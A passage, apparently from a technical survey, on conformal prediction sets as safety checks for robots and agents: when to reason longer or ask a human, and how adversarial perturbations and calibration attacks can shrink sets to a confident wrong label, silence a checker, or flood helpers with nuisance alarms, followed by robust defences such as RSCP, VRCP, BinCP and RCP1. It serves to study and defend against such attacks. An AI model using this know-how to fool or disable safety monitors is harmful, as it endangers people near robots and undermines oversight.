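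Only 12.4% of questions triggered the slow mode. On one set of 100 simulated searches, the success rate was 51.5% with quick answers only (average time 0.63 seconds), 62.8% with CovNav (0.72 seconds) and 64.2% with slow reasoning every time (3.40 seconds). On two other datasets, CovNav kept about two thirds of the benefit of constant slow reasoning.

The coverage guarantee adds very little here. Wu and colleagues set α to 0.5, so the set has to contain the right answer only half the time, which a coin toss between "yes" and "no" would also do. If the model is right on more than half of the calibration questions, its median score is below 0.5, and an answer then needs a probability above 0.5 to stay in the set. The two answers cannot both stay in, so the slow mode starts only when neither does. In effect, CovNav uses a tuned confidence cut-off. The best uncalibrated cut-off on the same 100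 searches gave 60.9% success, and a gap of two points is too small to show that calibration caused it.

Longer reasoning also cannot correct the robot's perception, because the language model receives the words "sofa" and "bed" rather than the image. If the sofa is really something else, the model will reason about the wrong object. When a label is doubtful, it is therefore more useful for the robot to look again than to reason longer. Perception errors caused between 45% and 52% of CovNav's failed searches, depending on the dataset, while errors in the language model's judgements caused about 20%.

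### Asking only when the set is large

If several options remain after looking and reasoning, the robot can still ask a person, but it doesn't have to ask every time two options remain. In *ENCP*, Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) tested this with simulated agents that follow written directions through scanned buildings. At each point, an agent chooses a neighbouring viewpoint or stops.

The researchers first show why calibrating on single steps works poorly. Most steps on a route are easy, so the threshold can fall almost to zero. With a 70% target, the sets of an agent called DUET contained only one action on average. The agent could almost never have asked a question based on set size, even though its sets missed the correct action at 39% of steps in new buildings.

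ENCP uses sequence-level calibration with an adjustment for the agent's confidence. The score of a route is

s = max over steps t of [ 1 − p(correct action) ] / [ 2 − p(most likely action) ]

When the agent has no clear favourite, the denominator grows, so an action can pass the cut-off at that step with a lower probability. With a threshold of 0.6, the minimum probability is 0.37 if the favourite has 0.95 and 0.10 if the favourite has 0.50.

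At a 90% target, ENCP's sets contained the correct action at 96.5% of DUET's steps in new buildings, compared with 85.4% for step-by-step calibration, but they averaged 6.7 actions instead of 2.6. The theorem's guarantee applies to coverage of whole routes. That coverage matched its target when the calibration and test routes came from the same pool, but when the test routes came from new buildings, only one of six combinations of agent and dataset met the target.

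Feliren and colleagues then let DUET ask for help whenever its set exceeded a chosen size.

| DUET asks when the set has | Help rate | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| (never asks) | 0% | 71.2% |
| more than 15 actions | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| more than 8 actions | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| more than 1 action | 68.7% | 98.8% |

The first questions improve the success rate most. Going from no help to a help rate of 6.4% adds almost one percentage point of success per point of help, while the last step in the table adds only about a fifth of a point. KnowNo's proof does not apply when the limit is above one action, because the agent may act alone on a set of eight even when the action it ranks highest is wrong. The researchers also note that help changes the rest of the route, so their coverage result does not certify the assisted runs. They compared the size limits on the test routes, so a limit chosen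 from this table would need to be tested on new routes.

### What the helper can see

In the ENCP test, help came from the simulator, which had access to the goal and the whole map and never made a mistake. Ren and colleagues likewise assume that the person answers faithfully. In their food-sorting task, which has three items, the robot asks a question at 58% of steps, or about 1.7 questions per task. If the person got 5% of questions wrong, the errors could spoil up to about 9% of tasks and lower the guarantee from 75% to about 66%.

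A real helper's mistake had a more worrying result in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. A Waymo robotaxi had stopped for a school bus and, according to the NTSB, sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. There was no crash, but the answer to a suitable question had made the car less safe. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had recalled its vehicles in December, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses that school year.

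The calculation with 5% errors assumes that people make mistakes independently of the robot, but a remote helper may rely on the same information as the robot. KnowNo turns its prediction set into a question, such as "Do you like peanut butter or not?" If the item is a meat patty, a user who sees only this question can truthfully answer "yes" and confirm the robot's mistake. KnowNo lets the person stop the robot when no option fits, but the person has to know what is on the table to do that.

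Showing the helper the camera image would reveal many labelling errors, since a person can usually tell a metal bowl from a plastic one. But if dirt on the lens hid the bowl, or the bowl was outside the picture, the helper would need a second camera, an earlier image or someone in the room. The robot should also ask "What is this object?" rather than "Which plate should the peanut butter go on?" when the label may be wrong, because the second question presupposes that the label is right.

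## Attacks that make a wrong answer look certain

Attackers can also cause perception errors. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a neural network give a wrong output. Researchers need a threat model to make exact claims about such attacks. A threat model is a statement of what the attacker may change and by how much. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) describes the usual one, in which the attacker may replace an image with any other image within a distance r of it. The distance is normally the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

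An attacker tries to change the top label when the target is an ordinary classifier. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) explains that an attacker targeting prediction sets tries to remove the true label from the set. The attacker can do this by altering the images the robot receives or by tampering with the calibration data beforehand. Most experiments study altered images.

### Where the proof of coverage fails

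The coverage proof relies on the score of the new object's true label, Sₙ₊₁, being equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 scores. With an attacker, this is no longer so. The engineers compute the threshold q from clean images, and the attacker then chooses the perturbation δ that makes the true label look as implausible as possible. The new score becomes

max { S(x + δ, y) : ‖δ‖ ≤ r }

where x is the clean image and y its true label. Nobody maximized the calibration scores in this way, so the new case is not exchangeable with the calibration cases. Its score is at least as high as the clean score and usually higher, so it tends to rank near the top, and the chance that it stays below q can be far less than 1 − α.

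*Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) proves that if no permitted attack can raise a score by more than M, coverage on attacked images is at least about the share of calibration scores that are no higher than q − M. For example, if q is 0.90, M is 0.20 and 60 of the 99 calibration scores are 0.70 or less, coverage is at least 60%. But nobody knows a useful value of M for an ordinary deep network, so the bound gives no meaningful guarantee there. Defences such as randomized smoothing, which averages the score over many noisy copies of the image, are designed largely to provide such a value.

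The Beta correction and whole-run calibration don't repair the proof, because both assume that nobody picked the new case with the threshold in mind.

Average coverage can also hide an attack. If someone attacks 1% of the objects a robot meets and succeeds every time, average coverage falls only from 90% to 89.1%. An engineer who audited a sample of the robot's prediction sets would be unlikely to notice, even if every attacked object was a person.

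### The attacker's task in the tree-or-person example

Suppose that the object in the tree-or-person example is really a person, and that an attacker alters the image slightly.

| | Clean image | Altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Person | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Free space | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Prediction set | {tree, person} | {tree} |
| Required distance | 4 m | 0.5 m |

The robot is now allowed to pass the person at 0.5 m. Because the set contains only one label, the robot has no reason to look again or ask anyone. The log would show a confident detection of a tree and the rule for trees correctly applied.

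The top label was already wrong, so the set was the only protection. The attacker could defeat it by lowering "person" from 0.12 to just under 0.10. An attacker can therefore remove the extra safety from a set most easily in doubtful cases like this one, which sets are meant to handle.

A set-based checker is harder to fool than a top-label checker when the model starts out right. For example, the model might give a clearly visible person probabilities of 0.80 for person, 0.12 for tree and 0.08 for free space. An attacker can fool the top-label checker by making "tree" overtake "person", but has to push "person" below 0.10 to fool the set-based checker.

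We can measure the difference in the network's raw outputs, since the gap between two labels' raw outputs equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If free space stays at 0.08, the attacker must shift that gap by 1.9 to change the top label and by 4.0 to remove "person" from the set, about twice as much. The class-by-class threshold from the earlier example keeps "person" in the set as long as its probability is at least 0.03, so removing it takes a shift of 5.3. That threshold would also have stopped the attack in the table, though an attacker who knew about it would have pushed the probability of "person" below 0.03.

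A prediction set adds a margin, but nothing in conformal prediction limits how far an attacker can move the outputs. Whether the margin matters has to be tested.

### Measured loss of coverage

Gendler and colleagues measured how attacks affect coverage on three standard sets of labelled photographs. CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 contain small images in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet has 1,000 categories. They calibrated on half of the held-out images and attacked the other half, over 50 random splits. The nonconformity score was 1 − p(label), as in the tree-or-person example, and the target coverage was 90%. Under attack, coverage fell to 27.3% on CIFAR10, 29.2% on CIFAR100 and 38.0% on ImageNet.

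The perturbations were tiny. For the CIFAR images, the permitted distance was 0.125, with colour values running from 0 to 1. That distance, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, changes each by just over half a step on the usual 0-to-255 scale. The attack was a standard one that uses the network's gradients to find damaging changes. It was designed to cause misclassification and did not account for the threshold, so an attack aimed at the sets could do more damage.

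Later work by Zargarbashi and colleagues also reports that coverage "drastically decreases" under perturbations that people cannot see. The size of the drop is less certain for other networks and tasks. All of these tests involve classifying single photographs, whereas a robot's detector must also locate objects and usually processes more than one image of each.

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) report what looks like the opposite result in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*. They used stronger attacks, arguing that a budget of 0.125 is small because 0.5 is customary for CIFAR images. Three conformal methods kept good coverage, but their sets grew to include nearly every label. On normal images, the same networks' sets averaged 1.03 labels for CIFAR10 and 2.39 for CIFAR100.

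Thresholds set on clean images are very unlikely to have produced this combination. Under such strong attacks the true label gets almost no probability, so a threshold that still includes it must be extremely loose. The thresholds presumably came from images attacked in the same way, which would restore exchangeability. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies how the results depend on the strength of the attack used in calibration. With an undefended network, the engineer can apparently choose between small sets that usually miss the true label and valid sets that exclude almost no labels.

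Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018), in *Cautious Deep Learning*, scored each label by how closely the image resembled that label's training examples. They expected an attacked image either to keep its true label in the prediction set or to resemble no label's examples and get an empty set, which they read as "I don't know". According to Gendler and colleagues, this score tends to resist attacks better in practice but has no coverage guarantee under attack.

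A checker that approves any action acceptable for every label in the prediction set will approve every action when the set is empty. The designer has to add a rule that treats an empty set as if it contained every label.

### Attacks that leave the label alone

In the table above, the attack changed the confidence but left "tree" as the top label. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) study this kind of attack in *Calibration Attacks*. Their overconfidence attack raises the probability of the top label, whatever it is. Their underconfidence attack shrinks the gap between the top label and the runner-up without changing their order. They ran both attacks with full access to the network and with access only to its outputs. When only the outputs are available, the attacker tries small changes and keeps those that help.

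One of their datasets consists of photographs of German traffic signs. A network that read 97.2% of the signs correctly gave these results when the attacker could see only its outputs:

| | Mean confidence | Mean number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.0% | – |
| Overconfidence attack | 99.8% | 12 |
| Underconfidence attack | 59.1% | 198 |

The overconfidence attack raised mean confidence by less than two points, but a safety checker is most concerned with the 2.8% of signs that the network misread. Even if every correctly read sign had reached 100%, the misread ones must have averaged at least about 93% to bring the overall mean to 99.8%. With the threshold in the tree-or-person example, any label above 0.90 excludes all the others, so a typical misread sign would have produced a wrong singleton.

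Raising confidence does no harm when the top label is right. An attacker who only wants to stop a checker from raising alarms therefore depends on mistakes the network already makes. Obadinma and colleagues also combined the two attacks, raising confidence in wrong answers and lowering it in right ones. The combination raised the expected calibration error on traffic signs from 0.02 to 0.42.

Monitoring the labels would not reveal these overconfidence attacks, and the detectors that engineers use against ordinary attacks did worse on them. On a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance, one detector scored 99.1 at telling traffic signs under ordinary attack from clean ones, but only 50.4 on the overconfidence version. Two other detectors scored 72.5 and 74.4 on that version. One reason may be that the attack had so little to change, since half of the signs needed only one query. When the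 attacker had full access to the network, however, all three detectors scored above 94 on the overconfidence version.

Averaging the outputs of two networks with different designs did not solve the problem either. When the researchers attacked only one of the networks, the pair's mean confidence on CIFAR-100 still fell from 92% to 71%, or to 64% with the stronger attack.

These experiments measured confidence and calibration error, not prediction sets, so they give no coverage figures. But they show that an attacker can move confidence over most of its range without changing any predicted label.

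### Silencing the checker or stopping the robot

An attack that causes overconfidence shrinks the prediction set to a single wrong label, so the checker doesn't intervene and the robot acts without slowing down or asking for help. An attack that causes underconfidence stops the robot or makes it send its helper too many questions. For example, if an attacker raises the confidence for "person" to 0.12 for every tree along a path, the robot has to keep 4 m from each tree and can't use a path 3 m wide.

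Some standard attacks lower a model's reported uncertainty without being designed to. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested CLIP, a network that matches images with text, on 16 datasets. On most of them, changing each colour value by at most one level out of 255 lowered both accuracy and reported uncertainty.

In other tests, attacked images of landmines and other explosives fooled a classifier, but the reported uncertainty was much higher than on clean images. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) estimated that uncertainty by running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off. An engineer might conclude that high uncertainty can warn of an attack.

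It would be a weak one, because the attacker had not tried to avoid setting it off. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) directly attacked the uncertainty estimates of networks that represent their weights as probability distributions. Raising the uncertainty on familiar images of digits was easy and made it nearly useless for telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Lowering it on unfamiliar images was harder, but worked increasingly well as the perturbations grew stronger.

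Obadinma and colleagues found a similar asymmetry. For traffic signs that started at about 90% confidence, lowering the confidence by ten points took 12 queries on average, while raising it by ten took 99. Part of the difference arises because going from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds by 11, whereas dropping to 80% only divides them by 2.25. Still, stopping a robot seems to take fewer queries than making it overconfident, at least when the perception model normally recognizes the object well.

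As with the conformal shield's stuck states, stopping is the milder failure only if the robot can stop safely. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that this kind of attack can leave coverage intact while making the prediction sets too large to use. The robot is then out of service even though the guarantee still holds.

An attacker can also trigger needless fallbacks so that wrong answers later get through. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes attacks that poison training data so that many inputs trigger a fallback, which increases reliance on costly human help. A helper who has answered many needless questions may not look closely at the next one. Operators may also loosen the threshold or turn the checker off. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) gives nuisance alarms as the reason that industrial condition monitoring gets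 switched off.

### The cruise-control experiment

One study reports that conformal sets on a vehicle's camera images stay reliable under attack. Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky (2025), in *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty*, built a controller that keeps a simulated car at a safe distance from the car ahead. Three neural networks each estimate the distance d from a pair of camera images and report a variance for their estimate. The system combines them into one estimate μ and one standard deviation σ, which grows when the networks disagree. The nonconformity score is

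|μ − d| / σ

and the prediction set is the interval from μ − qσ to μ + qσ. A less certain estimate therefore gets a wider interval. The researchers calibrated q on 10,000 simulated cases.

Li and colleagues then attacked recorded test images with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel once, by a fixed amount ε, in the direction that most increases the networks' training loss. The intervals widened as ε increased. They conclude that the system quantifies its uncertainty reliably even under attacks on the pixels.

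The choice of loss makes this less reassuring. For each network, the loss is

ln σ² + (d − μ)² / σ²

with that network's own estimate and variance. An attacker can raise it by making the estimate worse. But whenever the error is smaller than σ, which should be true of most clean images if σ is realistic, the attacker can also raise it by increasing σ. The attack thus pushes the networks towards reporting more uncertainty, so some of the widening may come from the attack itself. An attacker who wanted a collision would increase the estimated distance and hold σ down.

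A better attack could also avoid causing disagreement between the networks, which would remove that protection. Suppose the true distance is 15 m, q is 2, and each network reports a standard deviation of 0.5 m. If an attack moves the three estimates to 20, 15 and 13 m, the combined estimate is 16 m with a standard deviation of 3 m, and the interval from 10 to 22 m contains the true distance. If the attack moves all three to 20 m, the standard deviation stays at 0.5 m and the interval runs from 19 to 21 m. The controller has to keep at least 10 m from the car ahead, so it would calculate that it had 9 m to spare when it had only 5 m.

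The attacker in this experiment used the networks' gradients but not the threshold, the interval or the controller. The attack also took a single step, whereas the one Gendler and colleagues used takes many small steps and adjusts its direction after each.

The widening also did not preserve the guarantee. Li and colleagues report that the interval length needed for a given coverage grew with ε. They calculated that length from the true distances, which a car on the road does not know, so the car has to use the threshold from clean images.

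Finally, the attacked images never reached the controller. The driving tests covered only normal conditions and unfamiliar weather and lighting. The experiment is good evidence that this ensemble becomes less certain when a simple attack degrades its images, but it doesn't show whether the car would keep its distance from the car ahead under attack.

### How much evidence exists for whole systems

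No published experiment appears to test a complete conformal planner or safety checker on a robot, with camera images, against an attacker who knows how its conformal sets work. There also seem to be no tests with physical attacks, such as a pattern printed on clothing or an obstacle.

Several studies test a conformal checker without an attacker. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, evaluated a cruise-control filter in thousands of simulated runs, but the filter received the true state from the simulator, so perception errors could not affect it. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) used images, and its filter had up to seven times fewer safety violations than one with a fixed threshold. The test scenes differed from the training data, but nobody had designed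 them to defeat the filter. The full title of *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* ends with "Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction", but this refers to shifts in other agents' behaviour, not to an attacker.

Other researchers attacked robots without targeting the prediction sets. In *Highlighting the Safety Concerns of Deploying LLMs/VLMs in Robotics*, Wu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) altered the inputs of VIMA, a system that controls a robot arm from instructions and images. Rewording the instructions reduced its success rate by 19.4% on average, and changes to the images, such as blurring, rotation or an added white rectangle, reduced it by 29.1%. The code released as *On the Safety Concerns of Deploying LLMs/VLMs in Robotics* also includes attacks on KnowNo. These attacks are generic changes, not optimized to change the size of a prediction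 set, so a drop in task success would not show whether KnowNo had asked for help when it should have.

The closest match is ConfGuard, which comes from outside robotics and checks language-model agents that schedule machine maintenance. A network predicts from sensor readings how long an engine will last, and an attacker may alter the readings slightly. Arunkumar and colleagues accept that the coverage guarantee does not hold during an attack. Their monitor instead rejects predictions that conflict with the engine's recent history, since an engine's remaining life cannot rise and can fall by at most one cycle per cycle of use.

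They tested the monitor on NASA turbofan engine data against an attacker who knew its thresholds and decision rules. The monitor cut the share of cases in which the attacker succeeded undetected from 52.9% to 4.6% on healthy engines, and from 15.1% to zero on failing engines. It sent 2.7% of clean cases to a person. The same kind of attacker defeated a standard anomaly detector in 50.4% of cases, so knowledge of the defence matters a great deal. But the monitor's success depends on engines wearing out in a predictable way, and a robot has no such rule for an object it is seeing for the first time.

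Attacks may also work better or worse against a moving robot than on single images. Against PwC, an attacker would need to hide a chair in only one view, because the filter never marks floor as occupied again after clearing it. The map that Sundarsingh and colleagues use merges repeated measurements, so an attacker who can alter only one image has less influence on it. But a pattern printed on a person's jacket would appear in every view of that side, and merging the views would help only if the pattern failed to fool the robot from some viewpoints.

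## Prediction sets built to withstand attack

An ordinary prediction set can lose the true label under attack because calibration puts no limit on how far a small change to an image can move its scores. Several methods now provide such a limit and enlarge the sets to match. They aim for robust coverage. If an attacker may change an image by at most a distance r, robust coverage means that

P[ Y ∈ C(X + δ) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r ] ≥ 1 − α

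Here X is the clean image, Y is the true label, and C(X + δ) is the set the robot computes from the altered image. A case counts as a miss if even one permitted change removes the true label. The guarantee therefore holds for every attack within the radius, including attacks not yet invented. Like ordinary coverage, it is an average over objects.

*Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction* (Ghosh, Shi and colleagues, 2023) defines a weaker form of robustness for random changes. The method perturbs each calibration image many times, takes a high percentile of the resulting scores as that image's score, and calibrates on those per-image scores. For 90% coverage, the prediction sets could cover 94.7% of the perturbations on 95% of the images, since 0.947 × 0.95 is about 0.90. This is reasonable for sensor noise, but an attacker would search for the perturbations that the sets don't cover.

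### Averaging scores over random noise

Gendler and colleagues, who measured how badly attacks reduce coverage, also proposed the first defence, randomized smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP). RSCP makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise of standard deviation σ to every colour value in each copy, and averages the network's scores for them. If r is small compared with σ, the noisy copies of the altered image look much like those of the clean one, so the two averages must be close, however abruptly the network's scores change between single images.

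The limit is exact. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and the average on the clean image is p. The network that an attacker would most like to face gives a score of 1 to the noisy images furthest in the direction of the attack and 0 to all others. Moving the image by r then raises the average from p to

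Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ )

and no other network allows a larger rise. If RSCP uses Φ⁻¹(average score) as its nonconformity score, an attack can therefore raise that score by at most r/σ. Adding r/σ to the threshold restores the guarantee, because a true label that was below the old threshold on the clean image is below the new one on the altered image.

In the tree-or-person example, the threshold was 0.90. Suppose the probabilities are averages over noise and r is half of σ. Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28, adding 0.5 gives 1.78, and applying Φ gives a new threshold of 0.963. A label now stays in the set if its probability is at least 0.037 instead of 0.10. If "person" starts at 0.12, an attacker can push it no lower than 0.047, so it stays in the set.

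Protecting against attack makes the prediction sets larger on clean images too. The object with tree 0.80, person 0.12 and free space 0.08 now gets all three labels. The object with tree 0.95 and person 0.04, which used to get {tree}, now gets {tree, person}, so the robot keeps 4 m away.

### The flaw in the sampled version

Nobody can compute the exact average over all possible noise, so a program averages a few hundred noisy copies, which introduces random error. Yan and colleagues point out that RSCP's proof is about the exact averages, while its program uses the sampled ones with no bound on the error. A bound is hard to add because the threshold depends on all the calibration scores. If each of 10,000 scores independently has a 99.9% chance of being within its error bound, the chance that all of them are is about 0.005%.

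Their repair, RSCP+, treats the sampled average itself as the nonconformity score. Conformal prediction allows random scores, provided that the calibration cases and the new case get their noise in the same way, so the threshold needs no error bound. Sampling error then matters in only two places: the true label's score on the clean image and its score on the altered one. With N noisy copies, each sampled average is off in the harmful direction by more than

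b = √( ln(1/β) / 2N )

with probability at most β. RSCP+ keeps a label if

sampled score − b ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(q + b) + r/σ )

where q is the threshold from clean calibration images at the slightly higher coverage of 1 − α + 2β.

With this repair, RSCP+ returned the full label set for every image in all three of the paper's datasets. The paper attributes this to the raised threshold. Its settings of N = 256 and β = 0.001 give b = 0.116, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. With its r/σ of 0.5, the rule keeps even a label with a probability of zero unless q is below about 0.64. If q is 0.90, as in the tree-or-person example, q + b is more than 1 and the rule cannot exclude any label.

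Yan and colleagues made the sets useful by redesigning the scores. Raising the threshold adds few labels to the sets if few scores lie just above the old threshold. They replaced each score with its rank among 500 extra labelled cases, then applied a steep S-shaped curve centred on the 90th percentile. A score at the 89th percentile becomes about 0.02 and one at the 91st becomes about 0.98, so almost no scores lie near the threshold. They also retrained some networks while simulating the smoothing and the raised threshold.

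| Dataset | Average set before | Average set after | Gain | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 2.3 | 4.36 times | new scores |
| CIFAR100 | 100 | 18.3 | 5.46 times | new scores, retraining |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 59.1 | 16.9 times | new scores, tighter error bound |

These are the largest gains for each dataset, at a radius of 0.125 for the CIFAR images and 0.25 for ImageNet. Raising the number of noisy copies from 256 to 4,096 also helped, shrinking the average CIFAR10 set from 2.3 labels to 1.8.

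An ImageNet prediction set of 59 labels would help a robot very little, even though it is a great improvement on 1,000. Under the pessimistic rule, one dangerous label among the 59 determines what the robot does.

### Verifying the network instead

A neural network verifier is a program that calculates limits on a network's outputs for all inputs in a region, usually by tracking the range of possible values layer by layer. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) uses these limits in place of noise. Its method, VRCP, has two versions.

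VRCP-I calibrates as usual and runs the verifier on each new image. For each label, the verifier finds the lowest score the label could have on any image within distance r, and VRCP-I keeps the label if that score is at most q. The clean image is within distance r of the altered one, so if the ordinary set for the clean image contains the true label, the robust set does too.

VRCP-C runs the verifier only during calibration, to replace each calibration score with the highest value an attack could give it. These worst-case scores are exchangeable with the new object's worst-case score, so a threshold computed from them covers the worst attack and any weaker one. The robot then needs no verifier and runs its network once per image. But changing r requires a new calibration, whereas VRCP-I can use a different r for each image.

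Jeary and colleagues attacked test images with a radius of 0.03 for CIFAR10 and 0.02 for CIFAR100, and a coverage target of 90%.

| Method | CIFAR10 coverage | CIFAR10 set size | CIFAR100 coverage | CIFAR100 set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 87.8% | 1.7 | 89.0% | 6.7 |
| RSCP+ with new scores | 98.3% | 8.4 | 92.5% | 26.4 |
| VRCP-I | 98.6% | 4.5 | 97.1% | 22.5 |
| VRCP-C | 99.5% | 5.0 | 98.3% | 23.7 |

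VRCP gave smaller sets than RSCP+, whose results varied a lot with the extra cases used to redesign its scores. But the attacks were so weak that ordinary conformal prediction lost only one or two percentage points of coverage. To make up for that loss, VRCP roughly tripled the set size. The attack radii were between a sixth and a quarter of the 0.125 radius that cut coverage to under 30% in Gendler and colleagues' tests.

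VRCP has two advantages over smoothing methods like RSCP. It handles attacks that are limited by the largest change to any single colour value, and it works for predictions of numbers as well as labels. In one test, networks predicted the total reward in simulated games in which several agents move around landmarks. When an attack altered the description of the starting positions, coverage in one game fell to 74.5% with ordinary intervals but stayed at 96.6% with VRCP-C, whose intervals were about 64% longer.

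Verification is hard to scale. It took about 0.5 seconds per image for the CIFAR10 network and 7.2 seconds for a larger CIFAR100 network. Jeary and colleagues acknowledge that for large networks, exact verifiers take too long and faster ones give limits too loose to be useful. A robot's perception model is usually much larger than the networks they tested.

### Guarantees from one noisy copy

Smoothing works with a network of any size because it needs only the network's outputs, so later research tried to reduce the number of noisy copies. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, introduced BinCP, which asks a yes-or-no question about each copy: does this label pass a cut-off? The label enters the set if a large enough share of copies pass. A binary certificate is a formula for how far such a share can fall under attack. If the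 share is p on the clean image, it is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

on the altered one, so BinCP lowers the required share to this value. With p = 90% and r/σ = 0.5, the requirement drops to 78%. One calculation serves every image and label. BinCP needs about 150 copies per image for small sets, compared with around 10,000 for earlier methods.

RCP1, from Zargarbashi and colleagues, adds noise only once to each calibration image and calibrates as usual, but with a stricter error rate α′. It then adds fresh noise once to each new image and forms the prediction set as usual. RCP1 applies the binary certificate to the coverage probability instead of to individual scores, so it doesn't need to estimate an average.

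The proof starts with one object. Let c be the chance, over the random noise, that the set from its clean image contains the true label. By the binary certificate, an attack can lower this chance to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − r/σ). Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees that c averages at least 1 − α′ over all objects. Plotted against c, the certificate's lower limit is a curve that bends upwards, so its average over all objects is at least its value at the average c. Coverage under attack is therefore at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(1−α′) − r/σ), and the engineer chooses α′ so that

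Φ( Φ⁻¹(1−α′) − r/σ ) ≥ 1 − α

For 90% robust coverage with r/σ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(1−α′) must be at least 1.28 + 0.5 = 1.78, so the nominal coverage 1 − α′ must be at least about 96.3%. The required nominal coverage rises quickly with the radius r, and so does the number of calibration cases needed for a finite threshold.

| r/σ | Nominal coverage for 90% robust coverage | Fewest calibration cases |
|---|---|---|
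| 0 | 90% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 96.3% | 26 |
| 1 | 98.9% | 88 |
| 2 | 99.95% | about 1,900 |

With n calibration cases, the threshold is finite only if the nominal coverage is at most n/(n+1), which is about 98.0% for 50 cases. Since Φ⁻¹(0.980) is about 2.06 and Φ⁻¹(0.90) is about 1.28, the largest r/σ for 90% robust coverage is about 0.78. Above that ratio, every set contains every label. Calibrating the "person" class separately at r/σ = 1 would take 88 labelled examples of people, or about 2,900 labelled objects if 3% of objects are people.

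An engineer can also reduce r/σ by adding more noise, but the network then has to work from a noisier image. The ImageNet tests used σ = 0.5 on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, so the noise was often as large as the difference between grey and white. The networks could handle this noise because the researchers had either trained them on noisy images or first used a second network to remove much of the noise.

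RCP1's guarantee averages over the noise, so it holds only if the attacker chooses the change to the image before the robot draws the noise. If the robot reused one noise pattern, an attacker who learned it could break the coverage. Even with fresh noise, the sets vary more from one draw to the next than BinCP's do, so during an attack, a person could appear in the set for one frame and be missing from the next.

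Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested a version of RCP1 on street scenes. The program produced a mask of every pixel that might belong to a pedestrian, with a target of missing at most 15% of pedestrian pixels on average. Pedestrians filled 1.6% of the average image, while the ordinary mask covered 18.9% and the robust mask 25.2%, a third more. The robust mask missed 11% of pedestrian pixels on average, but with a standard deviation of 26 points, so in some images it must have missed a large part of the people in view. The radius was only 0.06 for a whole street scene, a tiny fraction of a brightness step per pixel.

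### What the guarantees cost to compute

RCP1 took about 2 minutes 46 seconds to process 5,000 ImageNet images on a data-centre graphics processor, or about 0.03 seconds per image. BinCP with 128 copies took about 5 hours 55 minutes, or about 4.3 seconds per image. A robot walking at 0.4 m/s would cover about 1.7 m while BinCP processed one image.

A proxy certificate reduces the computation needed for a different guarantee, that no permitted attack would change the top label. Randomized smoothing can certify this for a single image with about 2,000 model runs, using 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to test its stability. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the 1,950 runs with one. They run the full certificate in advance on a few hundred unlabelled images and note which ones fail. They then set a confidence cut-off that a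 single noisy copy of such an image rarely passes. The proxy approves a new image if its noisy copy passes the cut-off.

The total falls to 51 runs per image, but the guarantee becomes an average across all images. At most 5% of them may be approved with a label that the attack changed. On ImageNet with a radius of 0.14, the full certificate approved 70% of images, while the proxy approved 56% with a measured error rate of 2.3%. If the program runs the full certificate whenever the proxy refuses, approvals rise to 72% and the average number of runs rises to 829.

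| Method | Model runs per image | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| RSCP+ | 256 | prediction set |
| BinCP | about 150 | prediction set |
| RCP1 | 1 | prediction set, averaged over noise |
| VRCP-C | 1, after verification in calibration | prediction set |
| Full smoothing certificate | about 2,000 | stable top label for each image |
| Proxy, full certificate as fallback | 829 | stable top label, averaged over images |
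| Proxy alone | 51 | stable top label, averaged over images |

A stable label can be wrong. The proxy approved 56% of the images, but only 49% of all images were both approved and correctly labeled. If the network labels a person "tree" on the clean image, that label could still be certified as one that no small attack would change. A safety checker would need the prediction set to show that "person" was still possible. The paper suggests using proxies where a bounded rate of error is tolerable, such as auditing datasets or deciding when to run the full certificate.

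### Calibrating on attacked images

An engineer who expects a particular attack can apply it to the calibration images. A new image attacked the same way is then exchangeable with them, so ordinary split conformal prediction keeps its usual guarantee and needs only one model run per image. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) study what happens when the real attack differs from the assumed one.

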